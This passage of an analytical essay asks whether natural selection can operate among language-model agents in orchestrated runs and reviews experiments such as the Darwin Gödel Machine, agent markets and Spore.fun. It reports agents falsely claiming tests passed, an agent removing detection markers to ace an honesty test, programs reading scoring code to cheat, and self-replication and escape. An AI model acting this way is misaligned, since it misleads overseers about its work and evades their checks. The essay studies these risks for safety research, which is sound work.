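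By Boudry's test, the text in an orchestrated run can have such a stake. If a report of "all tests pass" makes the orchestrator more likely to reuse the notes that came with it, and those notes lead to similar reports, misleading wording helps the notes spread. This can happen without any subagent wanting anything. Such an effect would still be far from the inborn drives that worry Boudry, which he thinks would take a great many generations to evolve.

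Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other machines and copied themselves there. They grant that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but say the abilities could allow an ecosystem to start. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks some will probably escape eventually. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning for good.

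The remaining points concern public policy more than evolution. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that governments should act on the worst case when society could collapse. Boudry answers that the principle leaves out the benefits lost by giving up a technology, as he thinks happened with nuclear energy. He also objects to their warning of a "Wuhan moment" for AI, because the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild. They reply that their point was that people knew the routes by which such diseases emerge and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

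### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as evidence. This system, described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025), keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent from the archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version on benchmarks. The name comes from a hypothetical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, such proof is impractical, so the developers borrowed principles from Darwinian evolution to search for changes that improve measured performance.

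Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem, partly because the system also improves the coding ability it uses to change itself. Boudry sees it as breeding. Humans chose the two sets of coding problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and success on them largely determines which agents become parents. None of the agents reproduces outside the experiments, which Zhang and colleagues ran in sandboxes under human oversight.

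Boudry has the stronger argument about control, but a test chosen by humans can still favour a trait that no human wanted. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that one descendant agent got a perfect score on a test for whether agents claim to have used tools they never ran, even though the developers controlled reproduction and chose the test. The agent had removed the markers the test used to detect these false claims, but it had not fixed the problem itself.

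The line between breeder and ecosystem is also hard to apply in practice. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable criteria and propose checking an AI system for five properties:

- It can replicate or create instances on its own.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later agents.
- It has ways to vary them, such as rewriting.
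- Some pressure, such as a benchmark or a reward, favours some variants over others.
- It can act on its surroundings through a browser, a command line or cloud services.

The migration has all five ingredients of evolution to some degree once the orchestrator reuses notes. But an engineer may still have firm control of the orchestrator, so the list is more useful for identifying these ingredients than for identifying a loss of control.

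### How Darwinian is a population?

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book replaces the question of whether a population is Darwinian with the question of how Darwinian it is. Besides fidelity and variation, his measures include:

- **Competition** is how far one individual's extra offspring come at the expense of another's.
- **Smoothness** is how far similar individuals have similar fitness. Where fitness is rugged, a tiny change can turn success into failure.
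- **Dependence on intrinsic traits** is how far differences in reproduction come from what individuals are like, and not from where they happen to be.

A population with high values on these measures is a paradigm case, in which selection can gradually build complex adaptations. But fidelity can be too high, because perfect copying produces no new variants. Populations with low values still change, but often through luck or circumstances.

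Free-living digital organisms are close to the paradigm case of natural selection. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processing time, without anyone picking the winners. Boudry describes such systems producing parasites, parasites of those parasites, and arms races, all inside a sandbox. The table compares Tierra with two ways of using subagents. The scores are rough and would change with different designs.

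| Measure | Single fan-out | Nested run with reused notes | Tierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Nothing to measure, since workers have no offspring | High for short, blunt lines, low for qualified ones | High, with occasional errors |
| Variation | Some, mostly from the tasks | Limited, because copies of one model behave alike | Plentiful, from random errors |
| Competition | None over offspring | Strong if briefs or slots are scarce | Strong, over memory and processing time |
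| Smoothness | No differences in fitness to compare | Uneven, since a small change of wording can reverse behaviour | Uneven, since some errors are harmless and others fatal |
| Dependence on intrinsic traits | None | Partial, since the assigned directory also matters | High, though neighbours matter too |

A fan-out is hardly a Darwinian population. The run with reused notes is a marginal case, and it also has far fewer generations than Tierra. A few waves are enough for "check types only" to become common, but not for selection to build an elaborate strategy from many small changes.

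Copying between subagents makes the run even less Darwinian. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens as lineages exchange traits, because the branches of the family tree become tangled. If every subagent copies a useful line from its siblings, they no longer differ in that respect, so selection can't favor one over another for having it. The line itself can still spread, so copying weakens selection between agents more than selection between pieces of text.

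None of the five measures depends on who does the choosing, so a herd under a strict breeder can score as high as a wild one. Boudry and Friederich therefore add direction by an intelligent agent, which they consider the most important difference between AI evolution and the paradigm. An agent can direct variation by writing a change for a purpose, and selection by deciding what to keep.

### When the breeder is an AI

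The debate mostly contrasts selection by human breeders with selection without a breeder. An orchestrator fits neither case, and its subagents are domesticated only in the sense that another AI controls their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich briefly consider AI systems that direct their own evolution. They see no reason to expect such selection to be blinder than selection by humans, because the systems would plan ahead and apply explicit criteria.

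Planning ahead helps only with traits that the chooser can see. A dog breeder can watch the dog, but an orchestrator often has only the subagent's own report of its work. If it can't tell from the reports which subagents ran the tests, it can't select for testing, even if it understands why tests matter.

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a chosen trait, from unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without intending to, by keeping the animals they like best. An orchestrator that reuses the clearest notes selects methodically for clarity. If those notes also encourage skipping tests, it may spread that habit through unconscious selection.

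Lo and Zhao's model shows what can happen when a chooser judges by the wrong standard. In each generation, every individual takes one of two actions. Action *a* succeeds with probability p and action *b* succeeds otherwise. The outcome is the same for everyone, so all those who took the other action leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if a share p of its members takes action *a*. If the share is f instead, its loss of growth per generation is

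R = p × log(p/f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p changes from 0.4 to 0.6 when only one individual in 10,000 already has the behavior that is now best. Lo and Zhao measure how long the population takes to reduce its loss to 1% of the initial level. Selection alone takes about 145 generations. If the other individuals can also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and passing on the improvement, the time falls to 22 generations. If each generation also tries a random variant before learning, the time falls to 6.2 generations, or 3.9 with the best of ten variants.

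These results assume that an evaluator correctly identifies the best variant. Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator the wrong target. Individuals that follow the evaluator approach this target as quickly as they would have approached the right one, and more variants still speed them up, so they appear to be improving by the evaluator's measure.

Suppose an evaluator aims for 0.7 when the best value is 0.6. By their formulas, the distance from the evaluator's target, measured as a loss of growth, shrinks tenfold in the long run every 2.8 generations with one variant and every 1.6 with ten. Individuals that follow the evaluator never reach zero true loss, because they settle near 0.7 instead of 0.6.

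The population eventually recovers. Reproduction in the model depends on actual success, not on the evaluator's assessment, so the few individuals that behaved correctly from the start outbreed the rest. But the population's true loss shrinks tenfold only about every 51 generations, however many variants the others try. With a target of 0.62, the evaluator's mistake does less harm, but the same reduction takes nearly 1,400 generations because the correct individuals have so little advantage.

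An orchestrated run may lack even this slow correction. In the migration, the orchestrator's evaluation largely determines which notes reach the next wave. If it scores reports higher for sounding finished, subagents that really finished have no other way to leave more successors. The faulty code may cause trouble months later, when the company's customers use it, but by then the run is over. Running more attempts at each job and keeping the one that looks best would make the problem worse.

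The model is much simpler than a real run. It has no chance mutations, every variant moves towards the evaluator's target, and the target never changes. In a real run, an orchestrator could revise its standard after seeing a converted program crash, and the final test suite might expose the skippers. The result shows what happens if nothing corrects the evaluator, but not how often real orchestrators make such mistakes.

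### What depends on the label

Calling the selection natural or artificial makes no difference to the arithmetic. If skippers leave six times as many successors as careful subagents, the Price equation gives the same change whether the orchestrator preferred the skippers' notes or the careful subagents ran out of turns. In both cases, traits must be passed on with the same accuracy, and luck plays the same role.

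Whether the orchestrator does the choosing does matter for predicting which traits will spread. Under breeding, the orchestrator spreads the traits it rewards, along with any that accompany them or pass for them. When no one chooses, traits spread if they help text get copied within the system's limits on turns, tokens and slots. Neither process has to produce an agent that seeks its own survival, and Lewontin's conditions don't require one.

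A single run can involve both breeding and something closer to natural selection. An orchestrator that picks the best of five attempts is breeding. A cap on turns that stops careful subagents before they can pass on their notes is closer to natural selection, because the engineer who set the cap wasn't choosing between careful subagents and those that skip tests. Better evidence about the tests could keep the orchestrator from picking subagents that skip them, but it wouldn't change the effect of the cap, because careful subagents would still run out of turns.

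## Has selection been observed among language-model agents?

The sixfold advantage in the migration is invented, but several research groups have built working populations of language-model agents, and in one population selection clearly changed what the agents did. The researchers always supplied some of the mechanism themselves, so their results apply to orchestrators only where an orchestrator would supply the same parts.

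### The donor game

In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*) gave twelve agents 10 units of a resource each and paired them at random for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent decided how much to give up, and the other received double that amount. Giving increases the group's total, but each agent does better by keeping its own units and accepting gifts. Donors could see what the recipient had last given, so they could withhold units from agents that had given little.

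Vallinder and Hughes ran groups of agents for ten generations, five times with each of three models. After the last round of each generation, the six richest agents went on to the next and the program discarded the rest. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each wrote its own strategy. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents developed cooperation in three of their five runs. Groups of GPT-4o agents grew slightly poorer over the generations in all five.

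Vallinder and Hughes's setup meets Lewontin's conditions by design. Random sampling made the strategies differ, newcomers read the survivors' text, and a fixed rule removed the poorer half. It is less clear whether selection caused the changes. Newcomers in the Claude groups were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, while GPT-4o's newcomers were often less generous. This bias in how newcomers rewrite strategies could explain the changes without selection, and Vallinder and Hughes say that ruling it out would take a further experiment. In the best Claude run, the more generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations, a count that chance alone would often produce.

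The agents also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so they could work out a good strategy by reasoning, without selection. Every newcomer read the strategies of all six survivors, so none had just one parent.

### A market whose rules the agents never learned

In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues published an experiment that avoids these problems. In each of 25 rounds, twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one arithmetic problem of the form (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The copies differed only in their system prompts. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them the payment rule or whether their answers were right.

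Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors cost nothing, but each output token cost one unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it and picked one of the five most profitable survivors as a parent. Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation", and a new agent started with the rewritten prompt.

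A control condition had no money. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and picked the parents of their replacements at random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
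| Agents replaced per run | about 19 | about 50 | 50 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Rewriting alone may have made the prompts more careful, so Pilgrim and colleagues compared the final rounds across conditions. Both markets differed significantly from the control in accuracy, and the token market also differed in token use. The longer answers in the market with fines did not differ significantly in length from the control's, so selection may have played no part in their length.

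The token market is better evidence of selection than the market with fines. In the token market, selection favoured short answers and rewriting, if it had any bias, favoured long ones, yet answers became shorter. In the market with fines, selection and rewriting pushed the same way, so only the 27-point gap between 94% and 67% can be attributed to selection. That gap may understate the effect of selection, because the control replaced more than twice as many agents, giving any rewriting bias more chances to act.

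Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although payment did not depend on it. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work through a multiplication only by writing out the steps, and each step used tokens. An agent that wrote almost nothing usually got the answer wrong but still collected its 100 units. Average accuracy and average token use correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents in the experiment. They correlated at 0.78 in the control, so the correlation comes from the model and not from selection.

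In Sober's terms, there was selection for short answers and only selection of wrong ones, which were favored because they were short. An agent that could multiply correctly without writing out its steps would have done as well as any other. Biologists call traits that change together in this way correlated traits, and they know the effect well from breeding. Similarly, when an orchestrator accepts reports unchecked, selection for using fewer tokens can favor subagents that skip the tests.

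Selection pressure in the token market was severe. At the start, an average agent spent 309 units to earn 100, and at that rate it would go bankrupt in its fifth round. To last all 25 rounds, it could use at most 140 tokens per answer. The final population averaged 160, so it still spent more than it earned.

In the control, where only chance removed lineages, about 7 of the 20 founding lineages survived. The token market replaced agents at almost the same rate, but only 1.3 lineages survived on average. In eight of its ten runs, every final agent descended from one founder, which never happened in the control. The market with fines also ended with fewer lineages than the control, although it replaced far fewer agents.

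These changes happened quickly. Fifty replacements among 20 agents equal two and a half turnovers of the population, and 19 equal slightly less than one. Selection could therefore, in principle, have large effects in an orchestrator that runs only three or four waves, provided that success and failure differed as sharply as they did in these markets.

The variation was also unusually blind, because the model that rewrote these prompts was not told which market they were for or which prompts had made money. Even so, prompts in the market with fines came to include lines such as "Double-check your calculations". Prompts in the token market came to include "You are a silent calculator", although no person or model had decided that silence would be profitable there.

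Pilgrim and colleagues built all three of Lewontin's conditions into their experiment. They specified the rewriting, the copying and the removal of bankrupt agents, and they used a pilot to adjust the rewriting prompt, population size and number of rounds. The content of the winning prompts and the loss of accuracy arose without their direction. They present the experiment as one set of sufficient conditions, with a single model and a simple task, and they compare its design to an evolutionary algorithm. No agent creates, briefs or judges another, so nothing in the experiment resembles an orchestrator. They don't report how often a given instruction survived a rewrite, so the experiment provides no value of Q.

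They contrast their work with a bidding arena in which agents rewrote their own instructions and began misrepresenting their abilities in order to win contracts. That result is closer to drift than to selection, because each agent changed itself and none produced offspring.

### Copying successful neighbours

The agents in the arithmetic market never interacted, but in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose success depends on what others do. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for games in which selfishness benefits the individual but harms the group. Half of the requests were for selfish strategies and half were for strategies that put the group first. Each model then turned its strategies into short programs, 9,216 in all.

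A simulation gave 512 imaginary users one of these programs each. After every set of games, each user looked at one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's choice of model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(their payoff − own payoff))

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. This is a gentle rule. A user with the lowest possible payoff copies one with the highest only 73% of the time, and copying also happens 27% of the time in the opposite direction. Each user's model and attitude also had a 0.25% chance each of changing at random. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size.

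In groups of 64, selfish programs came to dominate all three games. Users who put the group first fell to 11%, 9% and 19% of the population. If payoffs had no effect, that share would average 50%, because random changes were equally likely in both directions. The total payoff fell to 4%, 23% and 15% on a scale where 0% is the worst possible result and 100% is the best. In groups of four, cooperation held up better in two of the games. Users who put the group first made up 40% of the population in a game about contributing to a common fund and 56% in one about sharing a natural resource, where the total payoff reached 91%.

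Willis and colleagues suggest that a small group will sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and that such groups do well enough for others to copy them. The rules of the common fund may also favor cooperation in small groups, because each unit paid in is doubled and then split among the whole group. A contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four, but only a thirty-second in a group of 64.

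The experimenters built in every condition for selection. They supplied the two attitudes, wrote the copying formula and made inheritance of the model and attitude perfect. A user who copied a neighbour received a new program of the same type, not the neighbour's own, so a clever strategy could not be passed on. No language model ran during the 2,000 generations. The models had written the strategies beforehand, and those strategies determined how much users gained by being selfish.

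### Agents that chose to reproduce

In all of these experiments, a program decided when to make a new agent. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let the agents decide in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid in a version of the classic simulation Sugarscape, where food appears and moving uses energy. An agent died if its energy ran out, and any agent with at least 150 units could use them to create another.

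The prompt gave no goal, but agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced when food was plentiful, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami used only this model in this test because unlimited growth made the others too expensive to run. Most agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, while a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first.

Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of "intrinsic reproductive drives". But the prompt listed reproduction among the available actions and showed each agent the names of its parent and descendants, which weakens that reading. Small changes in framing also had large effects elsewhere in the study. When two agents faced starvation together, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% after the researchers added a sentence calling the situation a simulation game.

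Variation and reproduction therefore arose without instructions, although the rules of the world made both possible. Inheritance is the missing condition. All the agents shared one system prompt, each remembered only its last three steps, and Masumori and Ikegami describe no text that passed from parent to offspring. An agent that saved energy before reproducing may have had more or fewer descendants than one that reproduced sooner, but nothing in the design would have made its offspring save energy too. Comparing parents' energy reserves at reproduction with those of their offspring could have tested whether they resembled each other for some other reason, such as living in the same rich patch of food.

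### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, which the company Phala Network launched in December 2024, let outsiders determine which agents succeeded. Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people mostly buy as a joke or a gamble, promoted it on X, and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose coin reached a total value of $500,000 could reproduce, and one that failed within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down. Offspring received a copy of the parent's settings with random changes. As Najarro and colleagues point out, the selection pressure came from markets and online attention rather than a benchmark.

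In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project through the agents' posts, its financial records and interviews with two developers. The founding agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The next three generations numbered six, four and one. By May 2025, only the founder was still running.

Average offspring per agent went from 2 to 3, then to 0.67 and 0.25. A slump in the market for such coins could explain the decline even if the agents did not differ. Hu and Rong conclude that hype influenced an agent's success more than any trait in its initial design. With 14 agents, even a strong effect of inherited settings would be hard to distinguish from luck.

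Traders known as snipers watched for new coins and bought up the first supply before anyone else could, which wiped out one early generation. The developers responded by spreading launches across several candidate coins, and later by having agents abandon any launch that looked suspicious. Hu and Rong compare this with an arms race between predators and prey, but the apparent adaptation consisted of patches that engineers wrote rather than mutations that had spread.

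Adam and Eve are more interesting as a case of variation. They ran on the same model with identical settings. But after two weeks of different conversations on X, Adam responded to a developer's proposal by rejecting any human involvement in the design of its offspring, while Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the text in each agent's memory and to random sampling. Nobody designed this difference, but it reached the plans for their descendants only because one of the developers turned the two answers into separate rules for the two family lines.

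| Experiment | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor game | From random sampling | Built in, from six survivors at once | Built in, with the richest half surviving |
| Arithmetic market | Built in, by ordered rewriting | Built in, through the system prompt | Built in, through bankruptcy and choice of parent |
| Social dilemmas | Built in, as two attitudes and three models | Built in and perfect for both | Built in, by a copying formula |
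| Sugarscape | Unaided | None described | Agents' own decisions, within built-in energy costs |
| Spore.fun | Built in for settings, unaided for memories | Built in for settings | Built-in threshold, with real traders deciding who reached it |

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Unlike these populations, a much larger system of agents was doing a job that someone needed done when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. The agents proved that the equations can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

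According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided its agents into groups and gave them different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that flow always stays smooth and others for a disproof. Agents could message others in their group. Nearly 100 of the agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then reassigned agents from other famous problems and added this result to their prompts.

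The company also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote follow-up prompts that drew on them. The group that found the solution had received such guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. The solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on this problem alone took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

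Lo and Zhao write that the search "resembles evolution" because it generated variants, kept the promising ones and passed useful information to later attempts. They use "Darwinian" more narrowly, for populations in which inherited behaviour stays fixed and only selection changes how common it is. The Navier–Stokes agents better fit what they call agent-directed evolution, in which agents produce variants of themselves, evaluate them and build on the best.

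There is little sign that the agents themselves underwent selection. OpenAI doesn't report that successful agents left more successors than unsuccessful ones. It moved existing agents and gave them new prompts, which doesn't create offspring. Although weights normally stay fixed during a run, OpenAI also switched its agents to a version of the model with more training partway through. This change reached every agent, so it gave none of them an advantage over the others.

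Ideas are better candidates. The groups produced different ideas, Codex copied some into new prompts and left others out, and agents could build on what they received and have their own results copied in turn. An idea in the prompt of a large group gained thousands of copies in one step. But this was breeding, because OpenAI's staff decided which problem deserved more agents and Codex looked for useful insights. Both could tell a good deal about quality from the mathematics.

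The account omits how many rounds of collecting there were, which ideas Codex didn't select, and whether working habits spread along with the mathematics. A single round would be a choice among variants, with no meaningful lineage. The agents sent roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens they produced, which suggests that most of what an agent wrote never reached another agent. The published figures are compatible with a careless habit either staying with the agent that developed it or spreading through the follow-up prompts.

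### A test on an ordinary orchestrator

Better records would help show whether selection has occurred among these agents. In a July 2026 letter, Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agent systems keep lineage records covering system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, deployment configurations and several items from model training. They want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable a model is. The letter contains no data.

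A history of every prompt and memory file would show what changed during a run like the migration, but not which agent's text led to which later agent. To measure fitness and fidelity, a researcher would also have to record:

- the full text of every brief, with the source of each line, whether an earlier agent's notes, a report, a shared file or the orchestrator itself
- the notes and reports that the orchestrator read and didn't use, because agents with no successors count too
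- each agent's model, template and assignment, including the size of its directory and the speed of its tests
- whether the agent ran the tests, according to the log of its commands and not its report
- how many turns and tokens it used, and whether it finished, ran out or was cancelled

Tracing the source of a line is the hardest part. Exact copies are easy to find, but a paraphrase may come from an earlier agent's notes or from the orchestrator's own tendencies. One remedy is to put a different harmless detail in each agent's notes, such as an unusual name for a temporary folder, and check which ones appear in later briefs.

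Records alone would not rule out common causes, so the researcher also needs to intervene. She could add the line "full tests time out, check types only" to the briefs of two randomly chosen agents before they start work, and an irrelevant line of the same length to the briefs of two others. In half of the runs, the orchestrator would choose whose notes to reuse, as usual. In the other half, the harness would choose the notes at random and the orchestrator would only rewrite them. These randomized runs would serve the same purpose as the control in the arithmetic market.

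If the line about tests gained more copies than the irrelevant one when the orchestrator chose which notes to reuse, but not when the harness chose, selection would be the likely cause. If it gained equally in both cases, the way the orchestrator rewrites notes would explain its spread. The runs would need at least three waves, because a single wave can show that the orchestrator preferred some notes but not that the copies were copied in turn. The experimenters should not tell the orchestrator to select anything. If it then reused no notes, the runs would have shown no selection.

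The statistics should treat each run as one observation. Pilgrim and colleagues did the same, because agents with a common ancestor are not independent. Suppose that each wave has ten agents, copying is perfect and the habit doubles an agent's expected number of successors. With about nine runs of each type, the expected difference after one wave would be two standard errors, but a study of that size would miss the effect about half the time. With 17 runs of each type, it would find the effect about four times in five. Imperfect copying would increase the number of runs needed in both cases.

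No one seems to have published such a test. Rana and Singh cite a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, subagents, skills and memory during one continuous run. These changes can persist, but they are improvements to a single agent, not competing variants with different numbers of successors.

Some of the necessary data probably already exists. Claude Code keeps its subagents' conversations, and OpenAI has counted the messages its agents sent. Researchers could use logs from past runs to measure how often orchestrators reuse notes and which lines last longest, but they couldn't determine why those lines lasted, because no one assigned the lines at random.

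## Which designs let a drifted variant outbreed the others?

Until someone tests an ordinary orchestrator, the system's design is the best guide to what selection could do there, because it determines how an agent gets successors. A variant can spread by outbreeding the others, which means making more copies than they do when there is room for all of them, or by outcompeting them, which means taking places from them when the number of places is fixed.

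Without such a test, the path of test-skipping through each design is a derivation, though researchers have observed some of the steps separately.

### Nested spawning

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system in which every subagent has the same tools as its parent and the same ability to create subagents. Siblings share no memory and can't message each other, so a behavior can pass from a parent to its descendants but not directly between siblings.

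The wording of a brief can change how many children an agent creates. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, which describes work at the AI coding company Cursor, reports that agents told to "generate many tasks" tended to generate few, and that "Generate 20-100 tasks" made them behave very differently. If an agent copies a line like that into its children's briefs, they inherit its tendency to create many or few children.

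Skipping tests could have the same effect indirectly. Suppose two agents each take half of the migration. The careful one spends most of its turns on slow tests and has time to brief two children. The other checks types only, has time to brief three, and copies its line about types into each brief. If every descendant does as its parent did, three of the five agents on the next level skip the tests, or 60%. After n levels, the skippers' share of the newest generation is

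3^n / (3^n + 2^n)

This comes to 88% after five levels, with 243 skippers against 32 careful agents. At three levels, a common default limit, it is 77%.

The variant spreads here only by outbreeding the others. Although 88% of the agents at the bottom skip tests, only half of the program goes untested at every level, because these agents share the half of the code that their founder received, cut into smaller pieces. The damage would spread if a later wave drew its notes evenly from all the agents at the bottom, since 88% of those notes would contain the line telling agents to skip tests.

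Copying errors slow the takeover or reverse it. Suppose agents that lose the line behave like careful ones. If each brief keeps the line 90% of the time, the skippers' share rises from 50% to 64% after five levels. If each brief keeps it 70% of the time, their share falls to 27%, even though their number grows from one to about 41.

### When the places run out

Growth like this soon reaches a limit on tokens or running agents. Suppose each level has room for only 20 agents, and the first has ten of each kind. The skippers request 30 children and the careful agents request 20. If the harness grants 20 of the 50 requests at random, about 12 places go to the skippers' children and 8 to the careful agents'. The table repeats this calculation for five levels, ignoring chance and copying errors.

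| Level | Free growth from one agent of each kind (skippers, careful) | 20 places (skippers, careful) | Skippers' share in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2 | 12.0, 8.0 | 60% |
| 2 | 9, 4 | 13.8, 6.2 | 69% |
| 3 | 27, 8 | 15.4, 4.6 | 77% |
| 4 | 81, 16 | 16.7, 3.3 | 84% |
| 5 | 243, 32 | 17.7, 2.3 | 88% |

The limit doesn't change the skippers' share, but it reduces the number of careful agents. Their number grows 32-fold with unlimited room but falls from ten to about two when there are only 20 places, even though each still requests two children. The habit now also harms the other half of the migration, which no longer has enough agents to do the work.

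A variant can also outcompete the others without requesting anything. Pilgrim and colleagues built an arithmetic market in which a lineage could grow only by replacing bankrupt agents. Their market is the clearest observed case of one variant outcompeting others among language-model agents.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a looser arrangement in which wealthy agents propose mutated versions of their own prompts and the system deletes agents whose wealth falls below zero. The replacement often runs on an amended version of the bankrupt agent's prompt, so an agent that fails can also leave a descendant.

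There is less evidence that an inherited habit lets a variant outbreed the others. The agents in the Sugarscape experiment multiplied exponentially, but their offspring inherited no text from them.

### Rounds that start from the last winner

An orchestrator can run several attempts at a job, keep the best, and start the next round from it. Suppose each round has ten attempts and one drifts into skipping the tests. The attempts compete for the ten places in the next round, so if that one wins, all ten start from its conversation or notes, and the share that skips tests can jump from 10% to nearly 100% in one round.

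A variant that skips testing can take over without much of an advantage. If one of the ten attempts in each round starts skipping tests and is no more likely to win than any other, there is a 41% chance that such an attempt wins at least one of five rounds. If finishing early makes it twice as likely to win as each rival, the chance is 63%. After such a win, careful work can return only if a later attempt resumes testing and wins.

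Automated searches for better algorithms work in much the same way, but they breed programs instead of agents. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.5 Flash was asked to write a cloud scheduling algorithm, it sometimes wrote programs that searched for the scoring code and used it to pick their answers. These programs typically scored above 0.015, while the best programs that didn't cheat scored about 0.01. A rule that always bred from the top scorer would therefore usually choose a cheating program if one existed.

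In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) warn that a single cheating program could dominate the choice of parents and spread its strategy through the population. They also found that more capable models produced cheating programs more often.

Always breeding from the highest-scoring agent can lead to lower scores than also breeding from others. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high scorers as parents, but it divides each agent's selection weight by one plus the number of its working children, so the weight halves after the first. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with a greedy one that always picked the top scorer. The original rule reached 50.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 39.7% for the greedy one, and 38.0% on Polyglot, compared with 30.0%.

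Breeding from the winner also doesn't always spread cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent repeatedly rewrote another's code over eight days. The system accepted a rewrite only if it beat the best version so far, and then used it as the starting point for the next. Seven of 99 proposals passed. On a separate family of tasks, the rate of cheating fell from 55% to 32% along this lineage, although nobody had selected for honesty. A plausible reason is that the grade came from private data that the agents under test never saw, so exploiting the visible score didn't help a version win.

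In the migration, the equivalent would be for the orchestrator to run its own tests on each attempt instead of relying on the reports.

### Templates that agents may rewrite

If a subagent edits the only template for converting directories, replacing "run the full tests" with "check types only", the change can reach every new subagent of that type at once, but there is no other template for the edited one to compete with.

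Competition begins when agents can write new templates from old ones. One agent might copy a converter template, remove its test step and save the result as a faster converter. Subagents made from the new template finish within their turn limits, so the orchestrator uses it for more jobs, and agents looking for a model for their next template find it first. Storing another template takes few resources, so the faster template's descendants can outbreed the original's. They also take work from the original's descendants because the number of jobs is limited.

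*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that evolve their own workflows. A way of cheating that is written into a workflow's blueprint passes to every descendant instead of ending with a single agent. Safety steps that reduce performance, such as a slow test suite, tend to disappear because variants without them score higher.

The evidence from real systems shows how stored text changes and gets reused, but not which version outbreeds the others. *SKILL-KD* (2026) followed repeated edits to libraries of skills, the written procedures that agents reuse. In one library, a rule about extracting numbers from documents shifted towards keeping units, then towards dropping them, and changed again when currencies appeared. Another library grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs tied to particular spreadsheet cells. Some edits overwrote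 useful skills. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that agents created and reused tools with potential security flaws in more than 76% of cases.

A variant would have a further advantage if agents could rewrite the rule for choosing among templates. A new line such as "prefer the converter that finishes first" would get the fast template chosen more often without improving it. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that rewrite even their own method of self-modification, but in its main experiments they could not change the rule for choosing parents. A preliminary experiment let the system try to improve that rule too.

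### Memory that every new agent reads

Cursor's newer system has a shared folder called the Field Guide, which the agents write and maintain themselves. Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the harness puts the folder's index into every agent's context at the start, and that the agents' only constraint is a line limit. Lin reasons that surprises are what is worth recording, because the model's weights don't change.

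A shared guide where agents record surprises could favour test-skipping in the migration. Agents record when tests time out but not when they run normally, so the guide gains the entry "Full tests time out, check types only" and no entry to counter it. Every new agent reads the guide, including those that careful agents create, so most of the next wave might skip the tests even if the original skippers had no more successors than other agents.

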